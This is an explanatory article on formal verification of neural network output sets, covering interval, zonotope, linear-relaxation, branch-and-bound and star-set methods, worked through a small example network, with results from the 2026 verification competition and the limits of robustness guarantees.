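# Formal analysis of neural network output sets and what it explains about predictions

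## What an output set is

Output set analysis is a part of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. It computes or bounds the set of outputs a neural network can produce from a given set of inputs. For an image classifier, the input set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a fixed amount in each pixel. A bound on the output set holds for all of these images, whereas testing can check only some of them. Engineers first wanted such bounds for safety, for instance to show that a controller never pushes a car's throttle past its rated limit. Researchers have since used them to study whether an individual prediction is stable, which input features it depends on, and whether some of those features are enough to guarantee it. These guarantees describe what the network does over a region of inputs, and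 methods differ in how much they explain about why it gave an answer.

### Networks, logits and margins

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, its features (pixel brightnesses, say, or the joint angles of a robot arm), and returns another list of numbers. It computes them through a sequence of layers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, describes each layer as multiplying the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adding a constant to each result, and applying a simple non-linear function. The most common such function is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training chooses the weights and constants. The difficulty comes from composing many of these simple steps.

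A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Most classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities, but the conversion preserves their order, so a proof about the prediction can use the logits directly. Such a proof can use margins, where a margin is the predicted class's logit minus a rival class's logit. There is one margin for each rival, and the prediction stays the same as long as every margin is positive.

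The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and two classes, a and b, with these logits:

```
a = x3 + 0.4
b = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)
```

At most one of the two ReLU terms is above zero, so b equals |x1 − x2|. The margin of a over b is g = x3 + 0.4 − |x1 − x2|. At the input (0.5, 0.5, 1), the logits are 1.4 and 0, so the margin is 1.4 and the network predicts class a. It predicts class b when x1 and x2 differ by more than x3 + 0.4.

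### The output set and its approximations

Let f be the network and I the input set. The output set is O = {f(x) : x in I}, the set of all outputs that f produces from inputs in I. Much of the literature calls it the reachable set.

If I is the whole cube of possible inputs, the example's output set is a rectangle. Logit a depends only on x3 and runs from 0.4 to 1.4, while logit b depends only on x1 and x2 and runs from 0 to 1. Because the two logits share no inputs, every pair (a, b) within those ranges is possible, and the margin takes every value from −0.6 to 1.4. The margin is lowest at (1, 0, 0), where class b wins by 0.6, so the answer can change within the cube.

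The output set of a real network can rarely be calculated so directly. ReLU networks are linear in pieces. In the example, the plane x1 = x2 cuts the cube in two, and g is linear on each side. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) showed that if the input set is a polyhedron (a region with flat faces), the exact output set is a union of polyhedra. Each further ReLU can cut the pieces again. Verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, a result cited in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). This means that no known algorithm for it is fast in every case.

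Most methods therefore approximate the output set, and the direction of the error matters. An over-approximation contains every possible output and may include impossible ones, while an under-approximation contains only possible outputs and may miss some. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) explains why an over-approximation is useful. If it contains no unsafe output, the network cannot produce one. For a classifier, an output is unsafe if a rival class's logit equals or exceeds that of the predicted class.

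The sketch below shows the margin g for three input sets. Each feature may move from the input (0.5, 0.5, 1) by up to 0.1 in the first set and up to 0.4 in the second, with x3 never exceeding 1. The third set is the whole cube. The vertical line marks zero, where the answer changes.

```
margin g              -0.6          0                          1.4
within 0.1  exact                   |                     [=====]
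            over                    |                 [=========]
within 0.4  exact                   |   [=======================]
            over        [===========|===========================]
whole cube  exact       [===========|===========================]
            under               [===|===========================]
```

The over-approximations here come from bounding the two ReLU terms separately, as if both could be large at once. For input changes of up to 0.1, this puts the margin between 0.9 and 1.4. The true lowest margin is 1.1, so the bound is loose, but the whole range is above zero, so no input in the set can change the answer.

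For changes of up to 0.4, the same calculation gives a range of −0.6 to 1.4, so the proof fails even though the true margin never falls below 0.2 and the answer stays fixed. The exact range over the whole cube is also −0.6 to 1.4, and there the answer does change, so the interval alone isn't enough to tell whether the answer can change. *UR4NNV* (2024) uses under-approximation to address this weakness of over-approximation.

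For the cube, an under-approximation is enough to refute the claim that the answer never changes, because the input (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) gives logits 0.6 and 0.8, a margin of −0.2. Since the network is continuous, the margin takes every value between −0.2 and 1.4 along the straight line from this input to (0.5, 0.5, 1). That interval, shown in the last row, contains only values the margin can take, though it omits those between −0.6 and −0.2. Ordinary testing also produces an under-approximation, since running a network on a thousand inputs gives a thousand points of the output set. One bad point disproves a property, but if all thousand are good, the property could still fail on the inputs in between.

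### What a verifier promises

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such properties. Liu and colleagues' survey defines the task as showing that f(x) lies in the set of acceptable outputs whenever x lies in the input set. The verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and an input that breaks the property is a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. The crude calculation above is sound but incomplete, since it fails to prove a true property for changes of up to 0.4. Complete verifiers avoid this by, for example, splitting an undecided case into smaller ones.

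The scoring at the field's annual competition shows how much weight researchers put on soundness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earned nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong result. When two tools disagreed, the burden of proof fell on the one reporting a violation, which is fair because anyone can run the network on a proposed counterexample, whereas a proof is much harder to check. Current tools can also return the bounds themselves. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool that won that competition, demonstrates this with a system that moves in discrete steps. Given a range for the current state, the tool computes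 guaranteed lower and upper limits for the next one.

Verification algorithms usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so all of these proofs carry a caveat. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) warned that rounding could make an analysis unsound, so that a system appears safe when it is not. The problem persists. Earlier editions of the competition tolerated small violations of the constraints, and Ladner and colleagues point out that this changed the problem being solved. One tool could prove a property while another returned a counterexample that met only the loosened constraints, and both could count as correct. The 2026 organisers dropped the tolerance on inputs and ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. This makes borderline verdicts repeatable, though they still depend on the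 environment. Rounding hardly matters for a margin of 1.1, but it might for a margin of a millionth.

### Where the idea came from

Attempts to explain networks by proof predate the current tools. In 1994 Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, attached an interval to each unit of a network and repeatedly narrowed the intervals, discarding values that could not occur together. If assuming the opposite output for a region led to a contradiction, the output was proved for the whole region. Thrun used this method to extract if-then rules from a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. One rule classed the arm's position as safe whenever the second joint angle was at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3, whatever the other three joints did. This rule covered 17.1% of all configurations. Each rule was exactly true of the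 network, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4% of the space, and it is hard to call a list that long an explanation. Thrun doubted that short rule sets could accurately describe arbitrary networks.

The modern line of work began in 2017 with the aim of safety. Lomuscio and Maganti asked whether a network could produce a given output from a given set of inputs. One test used a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. For a range of positions, speeds and angles with the pole leaning right, they checked whether the network's score for pushing right was always at least 100 higher than its score for pushing left. The solver found no exceptions, which established that the margin held throughout the range.

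In the same year, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) set the task of finding an interval that contains every value of an output and overshoots the true extremes by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, an acceptable answer for the example's margin over the cube could be anything from [−0.6, 1.4] to [−0.7, 1.5]. To decide whether a classifier could give a certain label, the paper proposes computing a range for each logit and checking whether the ranges allow that label's logit to be the largest. It presents this test as exact, but although the ranges are right whenever they rule a label out, they can also allow a label that the classifier never gives. Suppose two logits are x + 0.1 and x, with x between 0 and 1. Their ranges overlap almost completely, yet the first is always larger by 0.1 because both depend on the same x,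 which separate ranges don't take into account.

The test is still sound despite this loss, and it remains in use. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) count a prediction as robust if the lower bound of its logit is above the upper bound of every other class's logit. They also let a user test against one chosen class, because mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. Bounding the difference between the two logits directly is more precise, since it accounts for how they vary together.

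Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, allowed for this by bounding a user-chosen function of the outputs. If the function picks out one class's score, the result is that score's range. If it is the largest amount by which any rival exceeds the predicted class, the result shows whether the answer can change. Ruan and colleagues also used the width of the resulting interval to compare robustness, with a narrower interval meaning greater robustness. But the width alone doesn't determine whether the answer can change. In the example, changes of up to 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5, 1) give margins from 1.1 to 1.4, and changes of up to 0.05 around (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) give margins from −0.15 to 0.15. Both intervals are 0.3 wide, but the answer is fixed only in the first.

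Kopetzki and Günnemann (2021) proposed using output sets for explanation as well, in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, first posted in July 2020. They treated robustness, reliability and explainability as open questions about how networks behave, and addressed all three by computing over- and under-approximations of the output set. The same approximations would certify that a prediction is stable, separate reliable from unreliable predictions on inputs whose true class is unknown, and rank the features by influence. Whether output sets can answer all three questions depends on how closely the questions are related, and the small network gives reasons to treat them separately.

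### Four questions about a prediction

Output sets most directly show whether a network's prediction can change, and the result always depends on the input set. In the example, the prediction can't change for input changes of up to 0.4, but it can change over the whole cube.

The output set alone does not show which features matter. If x1 and x3 swap roles, the margin becomes x1 + 0.4 − |x3 − x2|, and the output set over the cube stays the same even though x1 and x3 now affect the margin differently. Learning which features matter requires comparing output sets as some features vary and others stay fixed, or computing something else. *Verified SHAP* (2026) observes that earlier work on formal explanation used verifiers for explanations closely tied to robustness. It instead applies ideas from verification to Shapley values, which measure a feature's average contribution to an output over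 all the orders in which features can be added.

Networks that compute their outputs differently can have the same output sets. Logit b, for example, could also come from the formula ReLU(2(x1 − x2)) − (x1 − x2), which equals |x1 − x2| but needs one ReLU where the original has two. The two networks agree on every input, so they have the same output set for any input set. Output analysis therefore cannot tell them apart, and a claim about the mechanism needs evidence from inside the network.

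The definition of O doesn't include the true class, so O alone can't show whether the network's answer is correct. If the correct label at (0.5, 0.5, 1) were b, the network would be wrong there, but the proof that its answer stays the same under every change of up to 0.4 would still hold.

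## How output sets are computed and bounded

Loose bounds on an output set are quick to compute, but they can fail to prove a true property. Interval arithmetic takes about as long as running the network a few times, while the time for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Most current verifiers start with loose bounds and tighten them only where they fail.

The example network shows what each method loses. Hold x3 at 1 and let x1 and x2 take any values between 0 and 1. Write z for x1 − x2, which then runs from −1 to 1. The margin of class a over class b becomes

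```
g = 1.4 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = 1.4 − |z|
```

Its true range is 0.4 to 1.4, so class a wins everywhere on this input set.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network. For a linear layer Wx + b, *Verified SHAP* gives the rule as

```
lower = max(0, W)·x_low  + min(0, W)·x_high + b
upper = max(0, W)·x_high + min(0, W)·x_low  + b
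```

where max and min act on each weight separately. To find the lower limit, a positive weight takes the low end of its input and a negative weight takes the high end. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output.

In the example, z and −z both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Adding them puts logit b between 0 and 2, and the margin between −0.6 and 1.4. Because the lower limit is negative, the calculation does not prove that the margin is always positive. A margin of −0.6 would require x1 − x2 to be 1 and −1 at once, which is impossible, but the calculation allows it because it bounds each ReLU separately.

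This loss compounds from layer to layer. Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019) compared an interval-style method with an exact one on networks for handwritten digits in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Seven pixels in an image of a "1" could each change by up to 0.7, and a network counted as robust if its single output stayed near 1. For a network with 141 neurons in six layers, the exact range was 0.91 to 0.96, but the interval method returned 0 to 10.22. The interval method took about 5 milliseconds, and the exact method took four minutes. On a network with 1,000 neurons in only two layers, the exact method did not finish within the ten-minute limit, while the interval method gave a range of 0.78 to 1.26, which Tran and colleagues accepted as proof of robustness. Intervals therefore suit wide, shallow networks better than deep ones.

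### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the relations that intervals lose. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, and contains every point that the formula below can produce:

```
Z = { c + β1·g1 + ... + βn·gn : each βi between −1 and 1 }
```

Two neurons that depend on the same βi vary together. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and each generator g replaced by Wg. Zonotopes can also describe input sets in which features change together. Kopetzki and Günnemann used a single generator to brighten or darken a whole image, with a small extra change allowed in each pixel. Their method proved more predictions robust on such input sets than the verifiers they compared it with, and did about as well as them on ordinary boxes.

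In the example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5β1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5β2, so z = 0.5β1 − 0.5β2 and −z = −0.5β1 + 0.5β2. The pair (z, −z) therefore lies on the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). Interval bounds would allow the whole square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].

ReLU is harder to handle. If a neuron's input is never negative on the input set, ReLU leaves it alone, and if it is never positive, ReLU replaces it with zero. Both cases are linear. A neuron whose input can take either sign is unstable, and there ReLU bends the set, so that the result is usually no longer a zonotope. A common remedy is to enclose the bent set in a slanted band. For inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. A new generator can cover the width of the band:

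```
ReLU(z)  =  z/2 + 1/4 + β3/4
ReLU(−z) = −z/2 + 1/4 + β4/4
b        =  1/2 + (β3 + β4)/4
```

The terms in z cancel, so b lies between 0 and 1 and the margin lies between 0.4 and 1.4. This range is exact. Although the bands are approximations, their slopes preserve the only property this proof requires, which is that the two neurons move in opposite directions.

The smallest margin between two classes over a zonotope has a closed formula, which Kopetzki and Günnemann use to score predictions. It equals the difference between the centre's entries for the two classes, minus the sum of the absolute differences between each generator's entries for those classes. In this example, the margin is 1.4 − 0.5 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.4.

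### Linear relaxation

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), two methods on which many later verifiers build, enclose each unstable ReLU between straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

```
α·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u·(z − l)/(u − l),    for any α between 0 and 1
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. *Verified SHAP* describes how such methods carry linear functions backwards from the outputs to the inputs. To find a lower bound on the margin, the program writes the margin in terms of the last layer's neurons, then replaces each ReLU with whichever line makes the margin smaller. It repeats this layer by layer until only the input features remain, and then substitutes the limits of the input set.

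With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper lines for the example are

```
ReLU(z)  ≤ (z + 1)/2
ReLU(−z) ≤ (1 − z)/2
```

The two linear bounds sum to 1 for every z, so b is at most 1 and g is at least 0.4, which is its exact minimum. Interval arithmetic replaced each ReLU with the number 1 before adding, which removed the dependence on z. The linear bounds keep z in the formulas until the two z terms cancel.

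The same calculation completes the proof that failed earlier, for changes of up to 0.4 around (0.5, 0.5, 1). In this range, z lies between −0.8 and 0.8, so the two upper lines sum to 0.8, and x3 is at least 0.6. The margin is therefore at least 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is again the exact minimum.

The tightness of the final bound also depends on the slope α of the lower line. The program needs a lower bound on b to compute an upper bound on g. Equal slopes for the two neurons cancel and give b ≥ 0, which is tight. A slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives b ≥ z, which allows b to be as low as −1 and g as high as 2.4, a looser bound than plain intervals give. α-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

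Even with the best slopes, linear relaxation can fail to prove something true. It succeeds in the example because |z| is largest at the ends of its range, where the chords touch the ReLU curve. Consider instead the function

```
t = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 0.5),    z between −1 and 1
```

The value of t is zero for negative z, rises to 0.5 at z = 0.5 and falls back to zero at z = 1. Bounding the first ReLU above by its chord and the second below by a line of slope α gives t ≤ (z + 1)/2 − 2α(z − 0.5). The tightest bound is 0.75, at α = 1/4. No choice of α can therefore prove that t stays below 0.6, even though t never exceeds 0.5.

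### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers remove the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. In a ReLU network, they usually split on the phase of one unstable neuron, which is the sign of its input. ReLU is linear within each phase, so the neuron needs no approximation.

Splitting once on the sign of z makes even interval propagation exact in the example. If z is positive, ReLU(z) is at most 1 and ReLU(−z) is 0, and the reverse holds if z is negative. In both cases b is at most 1 and g is at least 0.4. The split accounts for the fact that the two ReLUs are never both positive, which interval propagation alone misses. This only works if the program applies the condition on z to both neurons. If it narrowed only the first neuron's interval, both could still reach 1 at once, and the bound would stay at −0.6. β-CROWN, a further extension of CROWN, therefore builds the conditions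 from earlier splits into its linear bounds.

A single split on the sign of z also lowers the bound on t from 0.75 to 0.5, its true maximum, which proves the property. If z is negative, t is zero. If z is positive, the first ReLU outputs z, and a slope of 1/2 for the second gives t ≤ 0.5.

The full procedure keeps a list of undecided cases. It closes a case if the lower bound on its margin is positive, and stops with a counterexample if it finds an input with a negative margin. Otherwise it splits the case on another unstable neuron. When every phase in a case is settled, the network is linear on that case, and a linear program can find the smallest margin exactly. The procedure therefore always ends (in exact arithmetic), but u unstable neurons could require 2^u cases.

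A verifier can also split the input set. In the example, cutting the square of possible x1 and x2 values into quarters makes intervals exact, since b is at most 1 in each quarter. With thousands of features there are too many ways to cut, so tools tend to split inputs only when a network has few of them. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLU phases on larger ones.

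The 2026 competition results give some idea of how much splitting contributes. Ladner and colleagues describe a deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It returned 544 proofs in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines the same kinds of bound with branch and bound, returned 1,982. The gap probably overstates the value of splitting, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed properties that plain CROWN could prove. Splitting was hardly needed on a set of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple managed 120 of the winner's 121 proofs.

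A finished proof of this kind establishes the sign of the margin. Its cases show where the bounds were loose, not why the network made its prediction. A different bounding method would need different cases for the same network or, in the example, none.

### Splitting a zonotope by quadrant

Branch and bound is used to decide one property, so it can ignore any part of the output set that doesn't affect that property. Kopetzki and Günnemann instead approximated the whole set, from outside and from inside. Their method passes zonotopes through the network and splits each one at every layer by the signs of its points' coordinates. In two dimensions, the pieces lie in the four quadrants of the plane, and the paper also uses "quadrant" in higher dimensions. ReLU is linear within each quadrant because it leaves positive coordinates unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

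The part of a zonotope inside one quadrant is generally not a zonotope, so the method replaces it with a zonotope that has shortened versions of the same generators and a shifted centre. The over-approximation shortens each generator as much as possible while still covering every point of the original zonotope in that quadrant. The under-approximation uses a linear program to find the longest generators that keep the new zonotope inside the quadrant.

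The set in the paper's illustration has centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5). Its second coordinate runs from −2.5 to 4.5, so the method handles the parts above and below zero separately. Moving from the highest point back along the full length of the generator (2, 3) lowers the second coordinate by 6, from 4.5 to −1.5. The last quarter of that movement is below zero, so the over-approximation of the upper part can shorten this generator to 75% of its length. The resulting piece runs from −1 to 4.5 in the second coordinate and still includes some impossible points. The linear program for the under-approximation keeps about 58% of the generator, and its piece runs from 0 to 4.5. For the part below zero, the method builds a second pair of pieces and flattens them onto the horizontal axis, as ReLU would.

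The number of pieces limits this approach. A layer with D neurons has up to 2^D quadrants, and the pieces can multiply again at the next layer. In the running example, both neurons are unstable, so the method considers four quadrants. The segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) passes through only two of them and touches the other two only at the origin. A network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons each could need 2^150 pieces, about 1.4 × 10^45.

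Kopetzki and Günnemann therefore let the user cap the number of pieces, both for each zonotope at each layer and for the whole network. When the over-approximation exceeds a cap, it replaces several pieces with one looser box that still contains them all. The under-approximation drops pieces instead. On that five-layer network, raising the cap for each layer kept increasing the number of predictions proved robust, but raising the overall cap beyond 10,000 did not increase it further.

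Kopetzki and Günnemann compared these approximations with sampling on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They let each input pixel vary by 0.001, ran the network on a billion corners of the resulting input cube, and recorded the range of each output pixel. These ranges were about half as wide as those from the under-approximation, even when it was limited to 1,000 zonotopes. Sampling therefore missed at least half of the typical pixel's true range. The over-approximation gave ranges similar to those of the under-approximation, so both were close to exact.

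The size of the input space helps explain the result. An image with 784 pixels gives a cube with 2^784 corners, so a billion sampled corners are a negligible fraction of them. An output pixel reaches its extreme only if nearly every input pixel moves in the right direction, which almost never happens at a randomly chosen corner. Even a very large random sample is therefore poor evidence about the extremes of the output set.

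### Exact enumeration of linear pieces

Exact methods keep every piece of the output set instead of approximating it with a simpler shape. Tran and colleagues start from a polyhedron and process each layer one neuron at a time. They first compute a box around the set to identify stable neurons, which don't require splitting the set because their input doesn't change sign. For each unstable neuron, they split the polyhedron where the neuron's input is zero and set that coordinate to zero on the negative side. The union of the polyhedra after the last layer is the exact output set.

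For the example, this takes one cut at z = 0 and gives two pieces. On each piece the margin has a linear formula:

```
x1 ≥ x2:   g = 1.4 − x1 + x2
x1 ≤ x2:   g = 1.4 + x1 − x2
```

The formulas explain more about the prediction than the range 0.4 to 1.4 does. They show that raising x1 lowers the margin when x1 is already the larger of the two, and raises it otherwise. When the function has few pieces, the formulas describe it completely and are readable.

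An early exact method was so slow that Kopetzki and Günnemann concluded exact computation is infeasible even for small networks. As a baseline, they ran the 2017 algorithm from *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* on a flower classifier with one hidden layer of four neurons. It took about 15 milliseconds when each feature could change by at most 0.01, but at 0.02 it had not finished after more than three days. At 0.02, an over-approximation of the output set took 0.58 milliseconds and an under-approximation took 2.40.

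That conclusion was too general. Four ReLUs can cut an input set into at most 16 pieces, too few to explain a run of three days. Kopetzki and Günnemann themselves suspected that the baseline was slow because it stored sets as lists of half-spaces (the regions on one side of a flat surface), and applying ReLU to sets in that form can take exponential time. Other exact programs could already handle much larger networks. In 2019 Tran and colleagues computed exact output sets for ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Across six tests on a four-core computer, the output sets consisted of 16 to 345 polyhedra and took about 4 to 77 minutes to verify.

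Exact output sets can be used to prove properties that output ranges cannot. For one ACAS Xu network, Tran and colleagues compared the exact set with the ranges from Sherlock, a tool that bounds each output separately. The ranges were narrow enough to prove the standard safety property. But they overlapped a small region of outputs that Tran and colleagues had marked as unsafe, so Sherlock could not rule out the network reaching it. The exact set showed that the network never does.

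A better way of storing the pieces then made exact computation much faster. A star set has a centre and a list of vectors, like a zonotope, but allows any linear conditions on their coefficients where a zonotope only requires each to lie between −1 and 1:

```
S = { c + α1·v1 + ... + αn·vn : the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear conditions }
```

Both steps of the calculation take little computation in this form. A linear layer changes only c and the vectors. Cutting the set where a neuron's input is zero only adds one condition on the coefficients. According to the lecture slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, keeping only the points x with Gx ≤ h means adding the condition GVα ≤ h − Gc, where V is the matrix of vectors. In the example, the piece with x1 ≥ x2 is the original square with the extra condition β1 ≥ β2.

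*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that, on the ACAS Xu networks, exact analysis with star sets was more than 70 times faster than the polyhedron approach and up to 19 times faster than Reluplex, a 2017 solver that analyzes ReLU phases without constructing the output set. In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) developed another exact method, which runs in parallel and tracks the corners, edges and faces of each piece and how they fit together.

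Star sets are still in use. In the 2026 competition, nnenum, which is built around them, solved 98.4% of the 186 ACAS Xu problems but also returned one wrong answer. Each problem had a time limit of about two minutes. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days or never finished.

### Why verification is hard

Verification is hard because a verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem believed to be hard. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades.

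A small ReLU network can encode such a formula. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the term

```
ReLU(1 − (p + (1 − q) + r))
```

is 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it isn't. Inputs between 0 and 1 have no meaning in the puzzle, so the network also adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every variable x. This term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The sum of all the terms is zero exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. A proof that the output is always positive would show that the formula has no solution, and a counterexample would be a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

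This describes the worst case, and individual networks can be much easier. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas, which had up to 100 variables and were satisfiable in half the cases.

For ReLU networks, the number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters. A stable neuron is linear on the input set and needs no split, however many weights feed into it. Stability depends on the input set as well as the network. If x1 lies between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.4, then z is always positive, both ReLUs in the example are stable, and plain intervals give the exact range. On a larger input set, the same network has two unstable neurons.

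Even the number of unstable neurons gives only an upper limit on the number of cases. According to the lecture slides, each ReLU can double the number of sets, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs could in theory need 2^300 sets. Tran and colleagues found at most 345 polyhedra in its output sets. Many neurons were stable on the sets they tested, and many combinations of phases were impossible, just as z and −z can't both be positive in the example.

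How hard a network is to bound also depends partly on how it expresses its function, even though the resulting guarantee concerns only its inputs and outputs. The one-ReLU formula for logit b, ReLU(2z) − z, has half as many unstable neurons as the original but isn't easier for every method. Bounding its two terms separately puts b between −1 and 3, which is looser than the range of 0 to 2 for the original, while a single linear bound on its ReLU gives the exact maximum. Li and Nguyen's competition benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

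### What current verifiers can solve

The most recent broad comparison is the 2026 competition, which drew 11 teams, up from 8 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Its main track contained 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It adds several refinements to the methods above, including cutting planes (extra linear conditions that tighten the bounds) and an exact solver for smaller networks.

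Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It uses nearly every method described here, including zonotopes, star sets, optimised linear bounds and branch and bound. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes, solved 79%, and NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, solved 78%.

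Results for some of the benchmarks show that difficulty is only weakly related to size. Inputs are the features that can vary, and the last three columns give the share of problems each tool solved.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
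| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 79% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 89% | 55% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

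PyRAT did far better on VGG16 than on the drone controller, even though VGG16 has about half a million times as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 problems vary only a single pixel, which probably leaves most of the network's neurons stable, while the controller's problems cover whole regions of its possible states. A claim to have verified a network with 138 million parameters is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the input set.

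These percentages also depend on how the designers chose the problems. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, they removed problems that plain CROWN could prove. Another benchmark used six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN reached a verdict on 95% of 60,000 test problems. The competition then took 60 problems from these networks, deliberately including many that had been slow or had timed out, and α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them. Because the competition result measures progress on hard cases, the 95% figure is a better estimate for an ordinary image.

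Even small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, remain difficult to verify. Their attention layers multiply neuron values together and apply softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1. Unlike ReLU, neither operation divides into a few linear pieces, so a verifier has to split the ranges of the values, and no finite number of splits makes the operations exactly linear. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The properties to be proved allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255, a single step in brightness. α,β-CROWN's team again removed the properties that a simpler linear method could prove, and α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the rest.

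The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark's designers had also removed every problem for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that simply declared every problem proved would have lost no points. The result therefore can't establish whether ACT's proofs are trustworthy, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Some of the image generators also contain transformers, and the largest has 68 million parameters. The leading tools solved 20 of the 21 image-generator problems, but only five input values could vary in each, all within small ranges.

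## What output bounds show about the reliability of a prediction

If the lowest margin over an input set is positive, no input in the set changes the network's answer. Researchers built most verifiers to prove this property, called local robustness. How much such a proof justifies trusting the answer depends on how often stable answers are also correct, which varies greatly between tasks.

Kopetzki and Günnemann turned the guarantee into a score, computed from the zonotopes that approximate the output set. If the network predicts class a, its score against a rival class b is

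```
s_b = min ( c_a − c_b − Σ |g_i,a − g_i,b| )
```

The bracketed expression is the smallest margin over one zonotope with centre c and generators g_i, as calculated earlier, and the minimum runs over all the zonotopes. A positive score against every rival on an over-approximation proves that the answer can't change, while a negative score against any rival on an under-approximation proves that it can.

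### Stable answers that are wrong

The score doesn't use the true label, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones on its own. Exchanging the two logits of any two-class network produces a network that is wrong wherever the original was right. The margins keep the same size, so for every certificate for the original there is an equally strong certificate for the new network. If an input set contains two images with different correct classes, a certificate that the network gives both the same answer also proves that it misclassifies at least one of them. Guarantees about correctness need labelled data, as in conformal prediction, which bounds how often a set of candidate answers misses the true one.

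*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to be certifiable, distinguishes robustness from robust accuracy, the probability that an answer is both robust and correct. Recent results show that many robust answers can be incorrect.

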